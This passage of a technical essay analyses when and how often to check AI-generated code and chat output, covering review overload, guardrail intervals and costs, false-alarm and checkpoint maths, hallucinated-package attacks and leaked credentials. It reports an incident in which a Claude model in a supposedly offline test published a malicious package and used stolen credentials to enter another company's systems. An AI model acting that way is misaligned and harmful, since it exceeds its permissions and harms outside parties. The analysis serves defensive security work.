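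Agents may cope better with late findings than people do. Wynter's agents repaired most of the planted defects when they received CodeAssure's findings on a complete pull request. An agent has no other project to interrupt, and it doesn't need to open a dashboard if the system puts the findings into its prompt. The problems that Facebook's developers complained about are therefore smaller for an agent, and delivering findings at review instead of overnight has less of an advantage. However, if the original session is over, a new one has to reread the code, which uses tokens, and it may not recover the reasons behind some decisions. A nightly run would also come after the merge, so the flaw would already be in the shared codebase.

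Meta also used the agent in production for three months. Engineers reviewed 80% of its fixes and accepted about a quarter of all fixes. One complaint was that it was often hard to find an expert to review the agent's work.

### More pull requests than people can review

The shortage of reviewers is easier to see in a company where AI writes most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

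By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
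| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in the same period a year later. On the same scale, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. This rise came from the volume of pull requests rather than from reviewers doing less, since the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers.

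A merge gate that requires one colleague's approval can look the same throughout such a change, because a silent approval satisfies the rule just as a careful review does. The study can't show how carefully the silent reviewers read, and some may have looked closely and found nothing to say. But when a reviewer's silent approvals double and their comments don't, it's reasonable to suspect that many of the approvals are quick.

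Review also slowed somewhat. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the increase and more than about 73 hours in 2026, after a peak near 114. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review, including through AI review with automatic approval.

He and colleagues found no drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after AI-authored changes, developers opened bug fixes no more often than new features. The researchers call this evidence against a sudden decline, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss the flaw in `find_employee`, because the function does what the developer asked for and nobody has a reason to undo it until somebody misuses it.

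This evidence comes from one anonymous company that had unlimited budgets for AI tools and chose to set a target for output. Another company might accept fewer pull requests or hire more reviewers. AWS's argument for waiting depends on the later check being fuller than the early one. If people do the later check, there can't be more changes than they can read. He and colleagues suggest setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Changes that affect permissions seem like poor candidates for automatic approval because of the safety risk.

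### Other places where the analogy fails

Google chose its checkpoints to suit what engineers already do. Engineers build their code to try it out, and they expect criticism when they send it to colleagues. But an agent may write five files without building any of them, stop as soon as one test passes, or run its own draft before it reaches a checkpoint. The operator therefore can't rely on an agent to reach a checkpoint at a sensible moment, and has to build the check into the agent's tools.

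Early checks are easier to enforce on agents than on people. Google couldn't make all its engineers use the same editor, but whoever runs an agent decides which edit command it gets. If the agent has no other way to change a file, a check in that command runs on every edit. The main practical obstacle to early checks at Google therefore mostly disappears with agents, and the habits of human programmers are a weak reason to give an agent only late checks.

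Agents may also respond to false alarms differently from developers. Developers ignore useless comments, and after enough of them they ignore the tool. An agent may instead try to fix correct code, as Wynter's agents usually did when they had to look for problems themselves. Google can accept 10% useless comments at review because it expects the code's author to judge each one before changing anything. A team that passes the same comments straight to an agent may need a lower limit.

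Linting also depends on the author wanting the code to be free of flaws. The developer who asked for `find_employee` wants that, but someone who asks an assistant for a program that steals saved passwords from other people's browsers does not. Such a program can pass every test its author wrote, and a linter won't flag it if its syntax is correct, its types are consistent and its style is tidy. High fix rates for linter reports don't apply here either, because the person who receives the report wanted the code to be harmful.

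This person also has no reason to open a pull request. They can copy the program from the screen and use it, so it never reaches a merge gate. In AWS's pattern, the checks that could stop such a program are those on the request and on the complete response. Software teams' experience with linters doesn't show how well those checks would work.

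## How often to check: cost, false alarms and delay

Google and Facebook decided where to put their checks largely by seeing what engineers did with the results. The operator of a safety filter can also use a simple model to estimate how often to run it, weighing the cost of checks and the burden of false alarms against the harm from delay.

### The AWS example, recalculated

In the article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, a coding assistant writes functions of about 5,000 characters, and the guardrail checks the output every 50 characters. That takes 100 calls per function, or 1,500 calls for 15 developers. AWS calls this 1,500 requests per second, which is true only if the assistant finishes every function in one second. At 400 characters a second (about 100 tokens), a function takes 12.5 seconds, and the 15 developers generate 120 calls a second. Checking every 1,000 characters would reduce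 this to 5 calls per function and 6 calls a second for the team.

Even 120 calls a second is enough to cause the errors in AWS's scenario. *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* gives a default limit of 100 guardrail calls a second in nine regions and 25 in the others. The two developers in the pilot would have caused 16 calls a second, which is within both limits. Customers can ask for higher limits, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports that AWS doubled the default from 25 to 50 in two US regions. But a team that checks every 1,000 characters hardly needs an increase, since 25 calls a second would be enough for about 60 developers generating code at the same time.

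Changing the interval may be harder than the article suggests. AWS documents the 50-character default for Bedrock agents, where the setting is called `applyGuardrailInterval`. The article's sample code instead uses `guardrailStreamingInterval`, in a call that streams directly from a model. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026), which covers a third way of streaming, lists no interval setting. A team that changes the interval can check that the change took effect by counting its calls afterwards.

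AWS charges by the *text unit*, which holds up to 1,000 characters, and rounds up, so a 5,600-character text costs six units (*Amazon Bedrock pricing*). Each type of policy in the guardrail adds its own charge. The article treats every 50-character piece as a separate text that costs a full unit. The pricing page doesn't confirm this for streams, but if it's correct, checking a function against three policies uses $100 \times 3 = 300$ units at the default interval and $5 \times 3 = 15$ at 1,000 characters.

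The article's three safeguards probably count as only two policies, because its billing note includes attack detection in the content filter. The totals would then be 200 and 10 units, which is still a ratio of 20 to 1.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) lists content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 units. If all three policies are priced at that rate, checking one function costs 4.5 cents at the default interval (300 units) and about 0.2 cents at the longer one (15 units). If each of the 15 developers generates 200 functions a day, the team pays $135 a day at the default interval and $6.75 at the longer one.

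Waiting for more than 1,000 characters doesn't reduce the bill any further. If the filter checks $N$ characters in pieces of $I$ characters, and the pieces fit evenly, each policy uses

$$\frac{N}{I} \left\lceil \frac{I}{1000} \right\rceil \text{ units,}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 5,000-character function, this gives 100 units at $I = 50$, 5 at $I = 1{,}000$ and still 5 at $I = 5{,}000$, which is a single check of the finished function. A later checkpoint saves money only if the developer or agent discards or rewrites some of the code first, so that fewer characters reach it. AWS's figures are therefore a good argument for a longer interval but a weak one for giving up checks during generation.

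Input scanning offers a larger saving. Inline scanning checks the whole input on every turn, including the system prompt and all the earlier code. Suppose the system prompt has 5,000 characters, and each of 20 turns adds a 200-character message and a 5,000-character function. The input grows from 5,200 characters on the first turn to 104,000 on the last. The table shows the units for one policy over the whole session.

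| What the filter checks | Input units | Output units | Total | Cost at $0.15 per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input, output every 50 characters | 1,100 | 2,000 | 3,100 | $0.47 |
| Whole input, output every 1,000 characters | 1,100 | 100 | 1,200 | $0.18 |
| New message only, output every 1,000 characters | 20 | 100 | 120 | $0.02 |

So the longer interval alone reduces the total by about 60%. The rest of the 95% saving comes from not checking old text again, which is reasonable for text that the filter has already passed or that the team wrote itself, but not for a web page that an agent has just read.

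### How false alarms add up

Suppose a filter has a false-positive rate of $a$ on each check. A harmless function passes one check with probability $1 - a$, and passes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-a)^n$. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1 - (1 - a)^n.$$

The table uses $a = 0.1\%$ and assumes that all 3,000 of the team's daily functions are harmless.

| When the filter checks a 5,000-character function | Checks | Functions flagged | Functions flagged per day |
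|---|---|---|---|
| Once, when it is complete | 1 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Every 1,000 characters | 5 | 0.5% | 15 |
| Every 50 characters | 100 | 9.5% | 286 |
| Every 5 characters, or roughly every token | 1,000 | 63% | 1,897 |

A filter that raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks would interrupt nearly one harmless function in ten at AWS's default interval. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless functions over 100 checks, the filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% per check.

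Real checks aren't independent. A filter that rereads the whole function each time reads almost the same text at the 41st check as at the 40th, so it will usually give the same answer. Even a filter that reads only the newest piece may repeat a mistake, such as in a test file full of made-up passwords. Whatever the correlation, the share of functions falsely flagged is at least $a$, if all the checks agree, and at most $na$, if no function gets two false flags. For 100 checks at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 10%, so the 9.5% in the table is close to the worst case.

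Correlation changes how many functions the false flags fall on, but not their average number, which is $100 \times 3{,}000 \times 0.1\% = 300$ a day if every check runs. If the flags come in clusters of ten on the same function, they affect 30 functions a day, compared with 286 if they were independent.

Requiring two flags before stopping, a version of the rule that the Streaming Content Monitor uses, would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.5% if the errors were independent. But it would still interrupt all 30 functions with ten flags each. An operator can't use a false-positive rate measured on finished files to determine whether the errors are independent, so it's better to run the filter on harmless code at the planned interval and count how many functions it interrupts.

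### How long a flaw waits

If the filter runs at regular intervals of length $T$ and a flaw is equally likely to appear at any moment, the flaw waits half an interval on average. Adding the scan time $D$, the average delay is

$$\frac{T}{2} + D.$$

In the AWS example, the average wait before the scan is 25 characters at the default interval and 500 characters at the longer one. At 400 characters a second, that is 0.06 and 1.25 seconds. Most developers who will read the function before committing it wouldn't mind the extra 1.2 seconds.

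Commits and merges don't come at regular intervals, and the average wait is then longer than half the average gap, because a flaw is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If $G$ is the length of a gap and $E$ denotes an average, the wait before the scan is

$$\frac{E[G^2]}{2\,E[G]}.$$

For example, suppose a developer's commits are alternately 10 and 110 minutes apart. The average gap is an hour, but the average wait is $(10^2 + 110^2)/(2 \times 120) \approx 51$ minutes, compared with 30 if the commits were evenly spaced. A few long gaps can account for most of the delay, so a team that relies on checks at commit could also run one after, say, an hour without a commit.

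### The best interval

The delay and the cost of checking must be in the same unit to be compared. For example, an agent might edit a live internal service all day. Each check costs $c$ dollars, the agent introduces $r$ flaws an hour, and each undetected flaw causes $h$ dollars of harm an hour.

1. A check every $T$ hours costs $c/T$ dollars an hour.
2. Each flaw goes undetected for $T/2$ hours on average, so it does $hT/2$ dollars of harm.
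3. With $r$ flaws an hour, the harm comes to $rhT/2$ dollars an hour.

The total is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rhT}{2}.$$

The scan time adds $rhD$, but that doesn't depend on $T$. Setting the derivative $-c/T^2 + rh/2$ to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}}.$$

With $c = \$0.10$, $r = 0.05$ (one flaw every 20 hours) and $h = \$20$, the result is $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.447$ hours, or about 27 minutes.

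| Interval | Checks, per hour | Harm, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $6.00 | $0.01 | $6.01 |
| 10 minutes | $0.60 | $0.08 | $0.68 |
| 27 minutes | $0.22 | $0.22 | $0.45 |
| 1 hour | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| 8 hours | $0.01 | $4.00 | $4.01 |

At the best interval, the team spends as much on checks as it loses to undetected flaws. Doubling or halving that interval raises the total cost by only 25%, which helps because nobody will know $h$ precisely. If the true harm is $80 an hour instead of $20, the best interval is half as long, and the team's 27-minute schedule costs 25% more than the best one.

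The cost of a check, $c$, should include the cost of false alarms. If 1% of checks raise a false alarm and each one takes $20 of developer time to resolve, false alarms add $0.20 to the average cost of a check. That triples $c$ to $0.30 and lengthens the best interval to about 46 minutes. With these numbers, the team would save more by reducing false alarms than by finding a cheaper filter.

### Inspection and checkpointing theory

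The formula is much older than AI filters. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied how often to inspect a machine whose failure nobody can see without an inspection. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, set out their model, in which the machine fails at a random time $t$ with distribution $F$, and inspections take place at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, with $t_0 = 0$. If the machine fails between $t_k$ and $t_{k+1}$, the owner pays for $k+1$ inspections and for the time until the next one. The expected cost is

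$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}} \big[c(k+1) + h(t_{k+1} - t)\big]\, dF(t).$$

Finding the exact optimum takes trial and error. A simpler method, which *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* introduced, treats the schedule as a smooth density of $n(t)$ inspections an hour. In Kaio and Osaki's version, the best density is

$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{h\, r(t)}{2c}},$$

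where $r(t)$ is the failure rate at time $t$. If the rate is constant, the gap between inspections is $1/n = \sqrt{2c/(rh)}$, as before. If it varies, the number of inspections should follow its square root. An agent that makes four times as many mistakes in login code as in page layouts should therefore get twice as many checks while it works on logins, or more if those mistakes also do more harm. In a numerical example with an ageing machine, Kaio and Osaki found that this approximation cost less than 0.5% more than the exact optimum.

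The same square root appeared in computing in 1974, when Young published *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. A *checkpoint* in his sense is a saved copy of a running job, from which the job can restart after a crash. If saving takes $T_s$ and crashes are $T_f$ apart on average, the best time between saves is $\sqrt{2T_sT_f}$. Young's data centre needed 15 seconds to save and had a failure every 14.72 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the same formula for current systems.

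A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and a hidden flaw does harm until the next check. The two problems match because each of these periods lasts half an interval on average.

Young's formula is an approximation for failures that are rare compared with saves. Daly (2006) derived a correction in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*. If each save takes 5 minutes and a failure occurs every 24 hours, Young's formula gives an interval of 120 minutes and Daly's gives 117. With a failure every 15 minutes, the intervals are about 12 and 9 minutes. In the agent example, only about one interval in 45 contains a flaw, so Young's formula is accurate enough.

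Young also assumed that the operator notices a crash at once, but a password in a source file can go unnoticed. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) deals with errors that surface only later. The latest saved copy may then already contain the error, so the paper combines saves with verifications and calculates the best balance between them. Git commits are saves too and take almost no time, but an unchecked commit may not be safe to return to. The gate's record of checks shows which commits have passed, so nobody has to search the history for one.

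### Checks that miss flaws

The model so far assumes that the check catches every flaw. Suppose instead that each check catches a flaw with probability $p$, independently of earlier checks. The flaw waits half an interval for its first check and then another $(1-p)/p$ intervals on average, so the best interval becomes

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh} \cdot \frac{p}{2-p}}.$$

The 27 minutes fall to 24 for $p = 0.9$ and to about 15 for $p = 0.5$. Kaio and Osaki derive the same correction. They also show that, with a constant failure rate, the exact optimum has a longer first interval followed by shorter, equal ones, because a flaw may still be present after an unreliable check finds nothing. In one of their examples, with a 10% chance of a miss and no false alarms, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and the others every 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact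 solution, for any failure distribution, when checks both miss failures and take time.

Independence is a poor assumption for software, though. A secret scanner that has no pattern for `tiger-42` will miss it however often it runs. So $r$ should count only the flaws that the tool can detect, and a team worried about other flaws needs a different check rather than more frequent runs of the same one.

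The team also can't easily measure $r$, because it knows only about the flaws it has found. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible when the failure probability is unknown.

### Harm that starts at a boundary

The formula assumes that harm grows steadily with time, as it might while `find_employee` runs without its permission check. Most of the harm from the password can come as soon as it is pushed to a public repository, and a filter that runs every 27 minutes would find it about 13 minutes after the push on average.

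The decision at such a boundary depends on the crossing, not on an interval. Let $q$ be the probability that the artifact contains a flaw of the relevant kind, $p$ the probability that the check catches it, and $J$ the loss if the flaw gets across. The check is worth running before the crossing if

$$c < q\,p\,J.$$

If one function in 200 contains a password, the check catches 90% of these passwords, and an exposed password costs $500 to replace and investigate, the right-hand side is $0.005 \times 0.9 \times 500 = \$2.25$. A check that costs $0.10, or $0.30 with false alarms, is worth running. The check has to run on every push, so an agent that pushes 40 times a day needs 40 checks, whatever $T^*$ is.

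Some losses are irreversible, such as the publication of customers' medical records. If $J$ has no realistic upper limit, the check is worth running whatever it costs, and a team that can't afford it shouldn't let the artifact through. If a chat reply could do such harm, the operator has to hold back each piece of text until it passes the check.

Before an artifact crosses the boundary, $h$ may be close to zero. If a password in a private draft does one cent of harm an hour, the best interval in the example rises to 20 hours, which is longer than most drafts exist. At $h = 0$, the best interval is infinite, and only the check at the boundary is worth paying for. AWS's recommendation is correct in that case, provided that the draft stays private until that check.

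## What happens before a late check

A draft can do harm before its first check if someone reads it or a program runs it. Chat users read a draft almost immediately. Generated code usually takes longer to do harm, but an agent may run it within seconds of writing it, and a developer may push it to a public server the same day.

### Answers withdrawn from the screen

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has repeatedly displayed answers and then removed them. Fortune (2025) reported that it began to display an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replaced it with an apology. Reporters from the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status and received a full reply, which vanished "just seconds after" DeepSeek generated it. In a test described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a list of Chinese Nobel laureates disappeared as soon as the name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo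 began to appear.

These are cases of political censorship, not safety filtering, but an operator who removed dangerous instructions this way would have the same problem. In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, too, users can receive text before the filter has checked it.

The faster the operator reacts, the less text gets out. In the Nobel test, the reader saw only a few scientists' names, while DW's reporters got a reply they could quote. Someone who reads four words a second can get through 20 words in five seconds, which is enough for a home address or the dose of a drug.

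Deleting text from the screen also doesn't delete copies of it. *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025), from the US campaign group MRC Free Speech America, describes a test in which the group asked DeepSeek about an August 2025 protest in China. DeepSeek gave a long answer with a timeline and then erased it, but the group's researchers had already captured the text. Anyone who expects a deletion can record the screen, and a program that reads the stream can save every token as it arrives.

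### Code that runs before the commit

A coding agent usually runs its code before committing it, and the code may need other people's software to run. `find_employee`, for instance, calls a function named `connect`, which has to come from somewhere. It would normally come from a *package*, a bundle of code that somebody has published for others to use. Python developers get most packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers get theirs from one called npm. Suppose the agent adds a line that *imports*, or loads, `connect` from a package whose name it has guessed:

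1. The agent runs the file, and Python reports that the package is missing.
2. The agent runs `pip install` with the name it guessed.
3. pip, Python's standard installer, downloads whatever PyPI has under that name.
4. The package's own code runs on the machine, with the agent's permissions.
5. The agent runs its tests, which pass, and commits the file.
6. The gate scans the commit.

If the package is malicious, it may have had several minutes to copy files and keys by step 6. The gate also has little to detect, because the commit contains only a line that imports a plausible-sounding package, and the malicious code is elsewhere on the machine.

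Step 4 happens during an installation, which by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to pip's *Secure installs*. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that some packages arrive as source code, which pip first has to build using a program supplied by the package's author. That program can read, for example, the user's private keys for logging in to servers.

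pip has an option, `--only-binary :all:`, that refuses packages of this kind. But a package can also run code when a program imports it, and the handbook mentions an attack on a package called `lightning` that worked this way. In the example, the option would therefore only delay a malicious package until the agent next ran its tests, which is still before the commit.

npm has recently become stricter. Until this year, any package could include scripts that npm ran automatically before, during or after installation. Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs these scripts only if the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says that the approvals go into a project file that the team should commit, so a reviewer can see them. But approving a script takes one command, and an agent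 with access to the command line could run it. The team has to prevent that if it wants the approval to come from a person.

Version 12 also stops fetching packages directly from Git repositories unless the user allows it, because these packages could run code even with install scripts turned off. As with pip, a package's code can still run once a program loads it.

### Invented packages

The attack only works if the agent guesses a name that an attacker has registered. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models invent package names. The team had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, using prompts based on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.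 The team counted 205,474 different invented names.

Models often invent the same package names repeatedly. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each another ten times, and 43% of the invented packages came up every time. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the names it invents and register malicious packages under them. This attack is called *slopsquatting*.

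In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Share of named packages that didn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial | 5.2% |
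| Spracklen and colleagues | Open | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five newer models, one of them open | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python only | 24.7% |

Newer large models do about as well as the commercial models in the first study, but some small models that people run on their own computers still do badly. Retrieval, which gives the model reference material along with the prompt, reduced the 24.7% to 11.5%.

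Most of these invented names are harmless because the registry has no package by that name, so the installation fails. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all responses contained at least one invented name. If the registered names come up as often as the others, about two to four responses in 10,000 would include one. Only one of the 25 is known to have carried malware, although Churilov didn't inspect most of the others.

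The risk per response is therefore small, but an attack is cheap. Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160, and says neither registry reviews uploads from new users. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

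Looking up a package name before installing it doesn't protect against an invented name that an attacker has registered, because the package then exists, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. Raj and Sahu (2026) report in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the invented names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`. The popular image library Pillow is imported as `PIL`, so an agent that responds to an import error by installing `pil` gets a different package.

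The mismatch can also cause false alarms. Churilov at first counted 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 as invented, but 189 were correct import lines for packages that the registry lists under another name. A check that only looks up imported names would have flagged some correct code while letting `pil` through. Raj and Sahu's detector adds a second step, a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its PyPI record. A check like this has to run before the install command, rather than at the commit, to protect the machine.

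### Credentials in rejected pull requests

A password in a public repository can do harm as soon as it is pushed, even if nobody runs the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched a public record of GitHub activity, including pushes, to find repositories with AI-written code. Somebody looking for passwords could use the same record to find repositories with new code.

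A merge gate is too late to protect a hard-coded password, even if it rejects the change. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) scanned 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents, all from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Semgrep reported 853 new problems, including 48 hard-coded credentials. At least 41 of the 48 were in pull requests that the projects rejected.

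Anyone could read the credentials in those 41 cases while the pull requests were open, because pull requests to a public repository are public. A team that judged its merge gate by what reaches the main branch would still count these cases as successes. The pull requests in the study closed after a median of 0.9 or 1.5 days, depending on how well the commit messages explained the change, and the averages were more than four days. Closing a pull request also doesn't delete its commits from GitHub.

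The 41 findings may not all be real leaks, because Semgrep can also flag placeholders and passwords for test systems. Forty of the findings came from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, possibly from only a few pull requests.

### Flaws that stay in the code

Other flaws do little harm when they are merged but remain in the code for months. Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. They ran the static analysers ESLint, Pylint and Semgrep on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new only if it was on a line the commit changed. They then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the repository.

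The analysers found 484,366 new problems, but only 9.1% of the commits introduced any. Most (89.3%) were *code smells*, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Security problems made up 4.7%, and 1.7% of commits introduced at least one. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

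Of the problems that the team could track, 22.7% were still there at the end. The survival rate was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If projects removed problems at a steady pace, the oldest should have had the lowest rate, so projects may do most of their removal soon after the commit. However, the age groups may also come from different kinds of projects.

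The paper traces several individual cases:

| Flaw | Project | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Error handler that silently hides failures | ArchiveBox | Hours |
| Unused variable | Stirling-PDF | One day |
| Constant used but never defined | Intel's librealsense | More than three weeks |
| Database command that includes text from the user | Microsoft's Data Formulator | Several weeks |
| Variable used but never defined | Firecrawl | 42 days |
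| Web request without a time limit | A search tool | Not fixed, over a year later |

The Firecrawl flaw would crash the program whenever that line ran, and it still lasted six weeks.

These figures are estimates. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 86% of the reported problems were real, and the automatic judgement about survival was right 85% of the time. The figures cover only commits that carry an AI tool's name, and without human commits for comparison, we can't tell from them whether people would have done better.

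The projects could have run the same three analysers at each commit, so these problems are evidence for having a gate, but not for filtering during generation. A gate also only helps if somebody acts on its findings. Rabbi and colleagues' data suggest that reviewers often don't, at least for problems that Semgrep can detect. By my count from their table, 51 of the 354 merged pull requests contained a new problem (14%), as did 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). The pull request with the most alerts, 109, was rejected, but otherwise reviewers' decisions had almost no connection with whether Semgrep found a new problem. Some of the alerts may have been false, and reviewers may have had good reasons to accept others.

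A flaw that stays in the code can become harder to remove even if the faulty line is easy to correct. Suppose `find_employee` reaches the main branch without its permission check, and ten other functions call it within a month. Some of them may run for users who shouldn't see employee records. Adding the check would then break those functions, and somebody would have to decide who may use each one. Menzies and colleagues found that coding mistakes found late take only slightly longer to fix, but that result is an average over ordinary defects, so it is weak evidence about a case like this.

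Other people may also copy the flaw. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced a nonexistent package, `react-codeshift`, to an October 2025 commit that added 47 AI-written *skill files*, text files with instructions for agents. At least two of the files told the agent to run the package. By January, when Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from taking it, 237 repositories contained the instruction, mostly because people had copied the original repository.

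Some agents appear to have followed the copied instructions. Eriksen says that a new package nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads from automated systems on its first day and none afterwards, but `react-codeshift` kept getting one to four a day. He attributes these to agents, though he watched for less than a week, downloads by people trying the command would look the same, and his company sells security scanners. Even so, the command could have downloaded and run an attacker's code. Deleting the instruction from the first repository would have been easy in October, but by January that wouldn't have removed the copies.

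### An hour on a public registry

Publishing a package exposes everyone who installs it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test that was supposed to have no internet access but did. During the test, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 systems before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. The package also collected credentials from a security company's scanner, and the model used them to get into more of that company's systems.

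An hour is fast for a check after publication, but it was too slow for those 15 systems. If the installations came at a steady rate, a check after half an hour would have been too late for seven or eight of the systems. Removing the package prevents new installations, but it doesn't recover credentials that the package has already sent out.

Anthropic took longer than PyPI to notice. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar case, it reviewed 141,006 test runs on 23 and 24 July and found this incident and two others. The earliest of the three dates from April, though Anthropic doesn't say when the model published the package. It says that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

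This package was deliberately malicious, but a package with a serious accidental flaw could spread in the same way. The first-day downloads Eriksen describes suggest that automated systems fetch new packages even if nobody has heard of them, so a publisher can't assume there will be time to fix a mistake before anyone installs the package.

People who install packages can protect themselves by waiting. Robert reports that pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has imposed a 24-hour waiting period by default since April 2026. npm has offered a similar delay since February but leaves it off by default. All 15 systems would have avoided the package if they had waited a day after its publication, because PyPI had removed it by then. The delay works only if somebody else examines new packages in the meantime, and the scanners that do this must run on isolated machines.

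### When waiting costs little

Waiting for a checkpoint carries little risk if the draft can't affect anything outside itself in the meantime. An agent might work in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment) with no internet access, no real credentials and only packages the team has already approved. A malicious program running there would find nothing worth stealing and couldn't send data out. But somebody has to test the isolation. In Anthropic's case, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that this was false.

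Edits to text files are also easy to undo. If an agent rewrites `find_employee` badly, Git can restore the previous version, however long the bad one was there. Git can't undo what the code did when it ran, though. Reverting the commit that imported a malicious package removes the import, but the package may have already copied the developer's keys.

Code that nobody runs before review can usually wait too, such as a new function that nothing calls yet, provided it contains no secrets and stays on a private branch. Most of the problems Liu and colleagues found, such as unused variables, could also wait because they do no harm in the hour before a commit. It's less safe to assume that nobody will run the commands in a text file. The instruction to run `react-codeshift` was in files that look like documentation, and a reviewer who treated them as documentation might not have checked whether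 the package existed.

Sometimes a single setting determines whether running a tool before the review exposes anyone's data. The agent can safely run `find_employee` a hundred times if it connects to a test database of invented employees, but if it connects to the real database, the first run may copy employees' records into the agent's log.

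## Combining a light continuous filter with full checks at boundaries

Some drafts need a check before the next trust boundary because an agent runs them or a person reads them, but checking every draft thoroughly takes a lot of compute. Many systems therefore use a *cascade*, in which a light filter checks everything as the model writes it and a thorough filter checks only what the light one flags. A team can also run the thorough filter on everything about to cross a trust boundary, whether or not the light filter flagged it.

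### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the light filter on one item, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive filter, and $e$ the share of items that the light filter flags. The average cost per item is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

This is less than the cost of running the expensive filter on everything as long as $c_1 < (1-e)\,c_2$.

The cascade blocks an item only if both the light filter and the full check flag it. If the light filter flags a share $r_1$ of the flawed items, and the full check confirms a share $r_2$ of those, the combined recall is $r_1 r_2$. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. A false alarm from the light filter usually triggers one extra check and doesn't interrupt anybody, so the operator can set its threshold low.

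The team of 15 developers in the earlier example generates 3,000 functions a day. Suppose 15 of them contain a password. A light filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags about 73 functions, 13 or 14 of which contain a password. If the expensive filter confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the cascade blocks about 13 functions with passwords and 3 without. If the light filter costs $0.0002 per function and the expensive one $0.05, the team pays about $4.30 a day, compared with $150 for running the expensive filter on everything.

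The cascade misses about two of the 15 passwords. Most of these, 1.5 a day on average, are in functions that the light filter didn't flag. A better second filter couldn't recover them because it reads only flagged functions, so the light filter's recall, $r_1$, is an upper limit on the cascade's recall.

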